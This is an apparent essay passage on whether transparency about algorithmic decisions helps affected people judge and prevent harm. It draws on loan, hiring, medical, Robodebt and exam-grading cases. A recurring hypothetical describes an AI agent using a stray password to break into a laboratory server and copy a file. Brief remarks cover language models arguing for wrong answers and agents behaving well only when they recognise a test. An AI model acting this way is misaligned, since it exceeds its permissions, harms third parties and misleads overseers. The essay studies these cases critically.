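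These duties give decision-makers a reason to avoid opaque systems, because they can't check a system for unacceptable rules without knowing what its rules are. One program for screening CVs treated the name Jared as a sign of a strong candidate, presumably because the company that supplied the data once had a star employee called Jared. Someone reading a short list of the program's rules would notice this at once. Grant and colleagues imagine a program that rates everybody called Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. The name is so rare that a general description of the program could omit this rule and still be accurate about nearly everyone.

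Under this argument, the judge needs to understand her program before she decides, whether or not the defendant learns anything about it. She can satisfy the evidential duties by understanding it thoroughly, even if she tells nobody, and she may still violate them if she publishes its code without understanding it. So the argument also covers decisions that nobody has to explain. Grant and colleagues doubt that employers always owe rejected candidates an explanation of their reasoning, but employers still have to consider the candidates properly. This is a problem for the claim about affected parties, because the argument gives a good reason for transparency to the person making the decision rather than to the people affected by it.

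The reason can also be outweighed, as they accept. The argument is strong where a simple model predicts about as well as an opaque one, which they think is common, but weaker where the opaque system is much better. If a neural network finds breast cancers that radiologists miss, it isn't obvious that a hospital shows its patients more consideration by refusing to use it because nobody can state its rules.

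### Who made the decision

Practical duties are about what to do once the facts are known. Suppose an employer has promised a new post to one of her staff and then lets a program fill it. The program may assess everyone's abilities perfectly, but it breaks the promise if it gives the post to someone else because nobody instructed it to take promises into account.

Grant and colleagues argue that some decisions also require a person to make them. They imagine computer models that predict perfectly how each juror would vote by applying the same rules to the same evidence. Once a jury is selected, the jurors go home, and the models give the verdict that the jurors would have given. Grant and colleagues still find this objectionable, even if the defendant can read everything about how the models reached the verdict. When the models convict him, nobody takes responsibility for his punishment on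 behalf of the community, as jurors would, and nobody treats him as a member of that community by thinking carefully about his case.

Doubt that the juror models are really perfect may explain some of our dislike of them, but probably not all of it. A man whom the state sends to prison for ten years can reasonably want somebody to have thought about whether he deserves it. It is less clear that a customer has this kind of claim against a shop that refuses her a €500 store card. Grant and colleagues say that the duty varies with the context and that the benefits of automation may sometimes outweigh it, so their view allows both answers.

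The possibility matters for P3 because an account can mislead by giving too little detail about who decided. "A judge made this decision after seeing a risk score" is true both of a judge who spent an hour on the defendant's circumstances and of one who approved forty scores in an hour. The defendant received consideration only in the first case, so the account he is given would have to include something about how the judge used the score.

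Grant and colleagues write about decision-subjects. The laboratory's administrator is not one, because nobody was deciding about her, and so nobody considered her at all. But the idea extends naturally to her, because the company should have considered people whose passwords its agent might find when it decided what the agent could do. She can't learn from even a complete log of the break-in whether anybody did, because the company made that decision earlier.

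### Explanation and justification

A *motivating reason* is what led someone to act, and a *normative reason* is what counts in favour of the act. Suppose a loan officer approves a woman's mortgage because they play tennis together, although her income and savings would have qualified her anyway. The friendship explains the approval, but her finances are what justify it. A program has no motives, but we can still separate the causes of its decision from what makes the decision a good one. An explanation describes the causes, whereas judging the decision depends at least partly on the normative reasons.

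The causes of an automated decision often differ from the normative reasons for it because programs rely on proxies, measurable features that correlate with what matters. Suppose a program recommends that a patient switch from daily pills to a monthly injection, partly because of her postcode. Many people in her area work nights at a factory and forget their pills. She does too, so the injection suits her well. If she hears that the program used her postcode, she may reject good advice because the reason sounds silly. Hearing about the night shifts would help her more.

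Some philosophers conclude that we should ask for justifications instead of transparency. They propose that when one program makes a recommendation, a second program should write the best available argument for it, whether or not that argument matches how the first program arrived at it. A person then reads the argument and makes the decision. The philosophers claim this serves every purpose of transparency at least as well. A refused loan applicant should win her challenge only if the refusal was incorrect, so she needs to know whether good reasons support it. She can also plan more easily around reasonable standards than around a program's quirks. An auditor can compare the stated justifications to see whether the bank treats similar people alike. A loan officer who has weighed an argument can take responsibility for accepting it, which gives applicants a better reason to trust her.

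One example that seems to support this view is an algorithm that health systems in the United States used to identify patients with complex needs who should get additional help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have unequal access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

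Suppose the hospital tells one of these patients, truthfully, "We expect your care to cost $12,000 next year, and the programme is for patients above $15,000." She has five chronic conditions, and a white patient with the same predicted cost has three. She can't tell from this explanation whether the hospital has wronged her, because that depends on what the programme is for. If it is for the sickest patients, the hospital has overlooked her. If it is meant to prevent the most expensive emergencies, predicted cost may be a sensible measure, although she could still object that a hospital shouldn't give people less help because they received less in the past. She and the hospital could agree on every fact about the algorithm and still disagree about whether she was wronged.

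But the same case is also evidence that explanations matter. At the beginning of their study (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders can document disparities but struggle to find out why they arise. Their data gave them an unusual view of a working algorithm, so they could trace the bias to the choice to predict cost. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health and was much less biased by one measure. If a second program had written a sensible medical argument for leaving out each patient, those arguments could have distracted everyone from the mistake in what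 the algorithm predicted.

The main danger of an invented rationale is that a program built to justify decisions might argue in detail for bad ones, as language models did for wrong answers in the hint tests. Supporters of the proposal answer that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false fact or a bad inference, which a doctor or loan officer has a chance of catching. They add that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one.

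That is often true, but some misleading rationales contain no mistake. Suppose a program refuses an applicant because of a false entry about an unpaid debt. The second program writes that her income is rather low for the amount she wants to borrow. This is true, and a cautious bank could reasonably refuse her for it, but this bank routinely lends to people with her income. An auditor who compared many files might notice the inconsistency. The applicant can't, so she will save for a larger deposit instead of looking for the false entry.

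The proposal also depends on the person who reads the argument. If that person bases the decision on it, the justification becomes the actual reason, and the applicant can rely on it when planning another application. An autonomous system has no such person, so its second program would write a defence of a decision that the first had already made for other reasons. Improving that defence would change nothing for the next applicant.

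Sometimes the cause of a decision is part of what makes it wrong, as when a bank turns a man down because of his ethnicity. To judge the decision, he needs to know what caused it, even if his income would also have justified a refusal. The patient with the injection mainly needs a justification, while the applicant with the false entry mainly needs an explanation. People usually don't know in advance which kind of problem they have, so they need both, each clearly labelled.

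### What one person's account cannot show

Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to a bank for a loan. The bank approves 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B. It applies the same rule to everyone, and the rule doesn't mention ethnicity. Each of the 100 people it refuses receives a letter that accurately states their income, their missed payments and the score they needed.

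A woman from group B reads her letter, checks it against her records, and finds nothing wrong. She has no way of knowing that the approval rates differ, and she wouldn't find out even if all 100 refused applicants met and compared their letters. They would see that 60 belong to group B and 40 to group A, but they wouldn't know how many people from each group applied. If 400 people from group B had applied and the bank had refused 60, its approval rate for the group would have been 85%. To work out the rates, someone also has to count the successful applicants, who didn't get refusal letters.

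Now suppose the bank prints the two approval rates in every letter. Whether they are unfair depends on the standard, and an article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus (2020) in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader compares several. *Demographic parity* requires a program to treat the groups alike on average, here by approving equal shares of them, so the bank fails. Under a more lenient American guideline for employers, no group's acceptance rate should be below 80% of the highest group's. If we apply it to loans, the bank should have approved at least 48 people from group B, so it fails again.

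*Equality of opportunity*, as Kusner and Loftus describe it, requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. Suppose we could know who they are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70 | 45 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 56 (80%) | 36 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 30 | 55 |
| Approved among those who would not repay | 4 (13%) | 4 (7%) |
| Approved in total | 60 | 40 |

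The bank passes this test, because an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of approval in either group. But it fails a stricter test that Grant and colleagues mention, *equalized odds*, which requires the rates of both kinds of error to be the same in both groups. The bank approves 13% of the applicants in group A who won't repay, but only 7% of those in group B. In practice nobody knows these figures exactly, because refused applicants can't show that they would have repaid.

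Each standard can be defended. A bank that equalised its approval rates would probably have to lend to more people who can't repay, which may leave them worse off. But if fewer people in group B can repay because employers discriminate against them, a bank that satisfies equality of opportunity passes that injustice on. Kusner and Loftus make this objection about people with disabilities.

One test of fairness is whether the same person would have received a different decision if she had belonged to the other group. This seems to bring the question back to the individual, but it is hard to answer. If a bank has refused an applicant under a rule that ignores ethnicity, changing only her ethnicity won't change the decision. If we also change the effects of her ethnicity on her schooling and wages, the bank might approve her. To say whether the bank treated her unfairly, we first have to decide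 which of those effects it should answer for, and we can't decide that by learning more about the rule.

Porter and colleagues would call the system acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to its use. That is a sensible way to organise the discussion, and they want affected people to take part. But members of group B may object to a rule that passes on discrimination, and the bank's savers may object to loans that borrowers are unlikely to repay. Being affected gives each of them a reason to speak and often knowledge that others lack, but it doesn't make them impartial. One person's judgment of her own loan refusal therefore can't settle whether the decision was right, even when she has all the facts.

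Statistics have the opposite weakness, since they can hide a mistake in a single case. Taylor's advice to judge systems by their outcomes works for detecting the gap between 60 and 40 approvals. But if an odd rule about one rare surname led the bank to deny a woman in group B a loan, no auditor would notice that it had approved 40 people from the group instead of 41.

### Judging without an account

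People can judge some harms without an explanation, as with the fatal car crash whose cause investigators never learn. In the health-care study, the researchers compared scores with patients' health and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They could detect this disparity without knowing what the algorithm predicted, although they needed that information to find the cause.

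So moral judgment doesn't always require transparency about how a system works. But even judgments made without it depend on information about what happened, which somebody has to collect and let others see.

An outcome is a poor guide to whether someone decided in the wrong way. The court released Vanzetti, who was harmless, so its decision was correct, but it relied on random scores, and a different number would have put him in jail. If a court used TEALEAVES for a thousand defendants, an auditor would find that the people it detained were no more dangerous than those it released. Vanzetti is unlikely to ask how the court decided, and he can't tell from his own release that the scores are unrelated to how dangerous people are.

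The administrator can judge the break-in mainly from the outcome. She may see from her server's records that somebody used a password without permission, and she can reasonably conclude that this was wrong before she hears from the company. An explanation could change her mind in unusual circumstances, such as if the agent had broken in only to stop her server from spreading malicious software to a hospital. But the agent broke in to get a data file, so a full account of its reasoning would confirm her conclusion.

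She will find it harder to decide how much to blame the company. If no agent had ever done this before, the company may have been careless at worst. But if its staff had seen other agents use stray passwords and done nothing, they knowingly exposed her to the risk. She couldn't tell which of these happened from the log of this run, even if the log were true and complete.

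## Whether transparency to affected parties prevents harm

The laboratory's administrator can conclude that the company wronged her and still be unable to undo the harm, because the agent has already copied the file. According to P4, people who can tell that a system has wronged them can use this knowledge, alone or with help, to prevent or correct harm. Whether they can do so depends on what they and the operator do after the disclosure.

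### Routes from disclosure to prevention

Disclosure can reduce harm in several ways. People may avoid a system, as a job seeker might if she reads that an employer screens applicants with software. They may correct a false record, like the applicant with the receipt for her €4,000 debt. They may contest a decision that rests on accurate records, for example by arguing that a bank shouldn't hold a ten-year-old debt against them. Fear of exposure may also make operators more careful, which would protect even people who never read a notice.

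People can avoid a harmful system only if they hear about it in time and have an alternative. Deterrence depends on how likely and how costly exposure is. Suppose a bank saves €300,000 a year by not checking the debt records it buys, and a scandal would cost it €1 million. If it puts the chance of a scandal at one in ten each year, it expects to lose €100,000 a year, which is less than it saves. It would have a financial reason to start checking only if it put the chance above 30%.

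Correction and contestation lose people at every stage. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants in a year. It notifies 80% of them, and half of those understand the notice. A fifth of the people who understand it contest the refusal, and half of these win. So 800 people hear from the bank, 400 understand why it refused them, 80 complain and 40 get the refusal corrected. The other 960 wrongful refusals stand. Changing one stage at a time gives these results:

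| What changes | Refusals corrected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| The bank notifies everyone | 50 |
| Everyone who gets a notice understands it | 80 |
| Free advisers persuade three-fifths, instead of a fifth, to complain | 120 |
| The bank traces one complaint to a faulty data feed behind all 1,000 refusals | 1,000 |

The figures are invented, and real stages affect one another, since a clearer letter would probably also lead more people to complain. But even perfectly clear notices would leave most of these mistakes uncorrected. In the last row, one successful complaint is enough if the bank looks for the cause. The bank has to do this to prevent harm, because correcting 40 files doesn't stop it from making the same mistake next year.

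### Whether people notice mistakes

A person can correct a mistake only if she notices it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people do this. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people could also see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features, and others could not.

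In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so in one sense they understood it. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with cheaper apartments had the same result.

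The likely cause was too much information. People studying the formula overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note saying that an apartment was unusual almost removed the disadvantage of participants who saw the formula.

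These experiments predate today's language models and used a very simple formula, and the participants had little at stake. Most participants also probably knew little about New York apartments. An applicant knows whether she paid her own debt, so a list of facts might still help her. The results do suggest that a lender should put any unusual entry at the top of the letter and the weights at the bottom.

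Professionals may make better use of explanations. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparent medical AI can improve patients' outcomes because doctors can examine its reasons much as they would examine a colleague's. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a program recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic risk she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If the program had linked the patient's ethnicity to the wrong condition, she could have spotted the mistake and kept to her original choice. With an accurate but opaque program, she would have to either reject a recommendation that was probably right or give up her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it.

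Lim and colleagues think that doctors who work this way also keep their skills and learn things that help later patients. They cite a model that linked the outcomes of some cardiac-arrest patients to creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding which patients should get a particular treatment.

One objection is that a true explanation can still be useless. If a program recommends palliative care partly because the patient plays badminton, his doctor can't tell whether badminton indicates something medical or is just a chance correlation in the data. Lim and colleagues answer that designers should make clear how such factors matter and that hospitals should train doctors to interpret them.

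The evidence is mixed. Lim and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on automated advice, though the effect depended on the kind of explanation and the task. In another 2023 study, by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images of what the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance.

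Even where critical engagement works, the doctor receives the explanation, and the patient may never see it. The doctor can also act on it before anyone treats the patient. An autonomous system has nobody in the doctor's position, so its mistakes take effect before anyone can engage with its reasons.

Disclosure can even make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins that they saw only from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and the researchers told some of the guessers about this. These advisers' suggestions averaged about $20 when the guessers didn't know and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew allowed for the bias, but too little, and guessed less accurately than those who didn't know. The advisers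 may have thought that guessers who had been warned could look after themselves, or they may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice.

A company that warns the public about its agent's mistakes could similarly feel entitled to check the agent less. The comparison is loose because the advisers, unlike companies, had no reputation to protect. But a warning shifts part of the work of avoiding harm to the person who reads it.

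### Whether people can contest a decision

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes five ways a challenge to a decision can fail. The affected person may not know the reason for the decision, or she may know it but have no evidence to test it with. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it. She may be able to appeal, but under no standard for deciding who should win. Finally, she may win and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits its error but does not correct the record. Stewart argues that laws and research on explanation mostly address only the first problem.

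Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had an outcome. People who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11.

This difference probably exaggerates how much evidence helps, and Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the successes. People with strong cases are more likely to find lawyers who can get evidence. One researcher classified all the cases, and in borderline cases he counted claimants as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system. This made well-prepared claimants more likely to count as having access. The search for regulatory cases concentrated on settlements and formal findings, which made successes easier to find. So we can't use the figures to estimate how many of the bank's 1,000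 refused applicants would win with more evidence.

Evidence was also not enough when the law gave people no claim. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access but still lost, because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

Stewart proposes that affected people should be able to resubmit their case with changed details and see whether the decision changes. One successful case began in much this way, after iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, immediately rejected an applicant. According to the complaint by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, she applied again with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The EEOC examined results across applicants and found that the software automatically rejected older ones. The company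 settled for $365,000 in 2023. The applicant learned that her age mattered without any explanation from the company, but she had to give a false date of birth to do so. A legal right to test the system would have made that unnecessary.

### Robodebt and the exam grades of 2020

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, created false debts by averaging people's yearly income over fortnights. Welfare recipients got letters saying that the income they had reported didn't match the tax office's figures and asking them to explain. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, the system could bill them based on the average. By early 2017, recipients were comparing their letters online and talking to newspapers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, and his report that April recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but didn't settle whether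 the scheme was legal.

Some people also won appeals. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard them, decided that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. Officials could therefore correct one person's debt and keep sending the same notices to everyone else.

The practice ended because of a lawsuit by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no legal basis. It later agreed to refund about A$721 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, against averaging. Recipients could see that the arithmetic was wrong, but they couldn't see this advice, which would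 have been the most useful thing to disclose.

Disclosure led to a quick correction of England's exam grades in 2020. The government had cancelled the A-level exams, on which university places depend, because of the pandemic. Teachers instead proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the class. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a formula to bring the grades into line with the school's past results, so an excellent pupil was unlikely to get the top grade if nobody at the school had recently earned it. On 13 August, pupils received their grades and Ofqual published a long technical report on its method. The formula had lowered about 39% of the teachers' proposed grades.

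Critics pointed out that pupils in very small classes kept the grades their teachers had given them, which favoured private schools. Pupils protested in London and elsewhere. On 17 August the government abandoned the formula and gave every pupil the teacher's grade if it was higher.

The reversal took four days, compared with about four years for Robodebt. The pupils all received their results on the same morning and could compare their grades with their teachers' proposals. Universities were about to fill their places, so the government couldn't delay for long. It also corrected the grades of pupils who hadn't complained. The correction was imperfect, because some universities had already given places away and some teachers had proposed much more generous grades than others. But it removed the cause of the complaints for everyone, which Carney's decisions could not do.

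The pupils also had the support of parents, teachers and most newspapers. Many Robodebt recipients were poor and easily suspected of cheating. So the two cases differ in how much power the affected people had, as well as in what they knew.

### Seeing without power

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing into a system changes little if the people who see it have no power over it. Exposure doesn't deter an operator who has no shame and nothing to lose. Relying on transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on information, which not everyone has the time or skill to do. An organisation can even hide important information by publishing so much that nobody finds it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, institutions and software together, because the inside of one component may not explain what the whole system does.

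Defenders of transparency can reply that it was only ever meant to be one part of accountability. A tribunal or a newspaper can't act on a harm that nobody has told it about. Information can also give affected people power, as it did when the pupils learned how many others the formula had marked down. This reply is sound, but it makes P4 conditional. Knowledge helps affected parties prevent harm if someone who can change the system has to listen to them.

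### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially assists with them. Every year, employers must have an independent auditor check whether the software's results differ by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software. The law relies on job seekers to avoid biased software and on employers to fear bad publicity, because it doesn't forbid employers from using such software. It therefore tests both whether transparency helps people avoid harm and whether it deters employers from causing it.

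*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students looked for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used the kind of software the law covers, and some may have sent notices only to people who applied. Employers could also decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, for example because they gave the software's score no more weight than an interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The paper's title refers to the fact that nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing report is a violation.

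Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below the American guideline of 0.8. But auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Employers with bad results had good reason to withhold them, since the maximum fine is $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more.

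*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that many could look worse if they included applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know. Suppose an employer's software selects 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women, which gives selection rates of 50% and 42% and a ratio of 0.84. The software also selects 120 of 400 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 400 were women, the true rate for women would be 330 out of 900, or about 37%, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. A job seeker who reads only "0.84" can't tell that the true ratio could be this low. She may also struggle to find the figure, because the city keeps no public collection of the audits.

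In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department waited for complaints instead of looking for violations. It had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

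These failures are mostly due to how the city designed and enforced its law, so they don't show that a stricter law would fail too. The law also had some effect, as one employer told the researchers it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. Whether candidates benefited is unknown, because no law requires the employer to publish the biases of the recruiters who now read applications.

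### What AI developers disclose

Developers of foundation models, the large models on which many other products rely, mostly decide for themselves what to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores these companies, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this fall comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several of the 100 indicators more demanding and scored some companies for the first time, so it is hard to say how much more secretive the industry has become. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and attributes the overall pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

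Companies disclose least about areas such as how people use their models after release and what effects the models have. Affected parties need this information more than most of what the index covers. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026) found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covers.

Both indexes measure what companies tell the public. This information can help journalists, regulators and business customers, who may put pressure on the companies. But a developer whose agent had entered the laboratory's server could earn a perfect score without telling the server's administrator.

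### Harms that notice cannot prevent

Telling people about a harm after it happens can't prevent that harm. An agent with the wrong permissions could delete a laboratory's only copy of ten years of measurements in a few seconds, and an explanation a minute later wouldn't save the data. Prompt notice of such a harm mainly protects whoever might be harmed next. Delaying notice does more damage when the harm continues. If OpenAI's agent had copied a password from the Medicare portal, someone could have kept using it until OpenAI reported the breach.

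Notice also does little to prevent small harms spread across many people, such as the five cents a year that the trading program costs each shopper. Shoppers can't avoid buying food, and five cents is too little to justify the time it takes to complain.

### Costs of disclosure

Disclosure can also harm people by exposing private information. In the New York audits, for example, employers could fill the gaps in their figures by making every applicant state her race and sex, but some applicants leave these questions blank because they fear discrimination. To show a refused borrower that it treated her like similar applicants, a bank would have to reveal something about them, and in a small town she might recognise them.

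Letting people test a system can also weaken its security. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks payments above a secret limit between €0 and €10,000. A thief who can test it as often as he likes tries €5,000, then €2,500 or €7,500, halving the range each time. After 14 tries he knows the limit to within a euro. Stewart's right to test decisions with changed details would help the thief as much as an honest customer. Stewart suggests that only licensed representatives should run the tests in high-risk areas. This seems a reasonable compromise, although customers would then depend on finding a representative.

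The order of disclosure matters too. If an agent enters a server through a flaw in common software, the company should tell the server's owner at once but wait to publish the details until the software's maker has repaired the flaw. Publishing earlier would expose everyone else who uses the software. Until the details are published, those users remain at risk without knowing it, so the company and the software's maker need a deadline.

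### Testing, independent audit and liability

Testing before release can prevent harms that no notice could undo, and it doesn't require understanding how the system works. Lim and colleagues point out that testers can check a black-box medical program for accuracy and fairness by comparing many of its recommendations with existing data. Similarly, a company could let its agent work in an isolated copy of some websites, leave passwords where the agent can find them, and see whether it uses them. If it uses none in 500 runs, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. But if the released agent came across such passwords in 10,000 tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 60 break-ins a day. The agent might also behave well only because it recognises the test, and testers can't check for harms they haven't thought of.

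Independent audits can continue after release and find patterns that no affected person could see. To prevent harm, they need access to the system, a standard it must meet, and consequences if it doesn't. Local Law 144 has no such standard, and even a careless audit could comply with the city's rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether auditors should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process, how they should get access, or how to interpret what they find.

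Liability makes operators pay for harm, which can deter those who don't mind embarrassment. If compensation raised the cost of a scandal for the bank from €1 million to €4 million, a one-in-ten chance of scandal would mean an expected loss of €400,000, and checking the debt records would become cheaper than taking the risk. Victims also need to understand less when the law requires the operator to justify its system. New York State changed its human rights law in this direction in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. If hiring software puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the employer has to show that the software is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory method would do.

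However, liability can discourage disclosure, because an audit that the city makes an employer publish may become a rejected candidate's best evidence against that employer. Legislators could protect employers who promptly publish bad results and fix the software, but candidates it had already rejected might then get less compensation. Another option is to require disclosure and also ban discrimination, so that disclosing a discriminatory effect doesn't excuse it. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has forbidden uses with a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

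People can't hold anyone liable for a harm they don't know about. Derek Mobley applied for more than 150 jobs through the website of Workday, which supplies hiring software. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* reports that he sued after realising that one of the replies came from a bot. In 2024 a federal court allowed his claims against Workday to proceed, and in 2025 it conditionally allowed a collective action on behalf of older applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. Mobley knew where he had applied, but an administrator whose records show only that somebody logged in with a stolen password doesn't know whom to sue.
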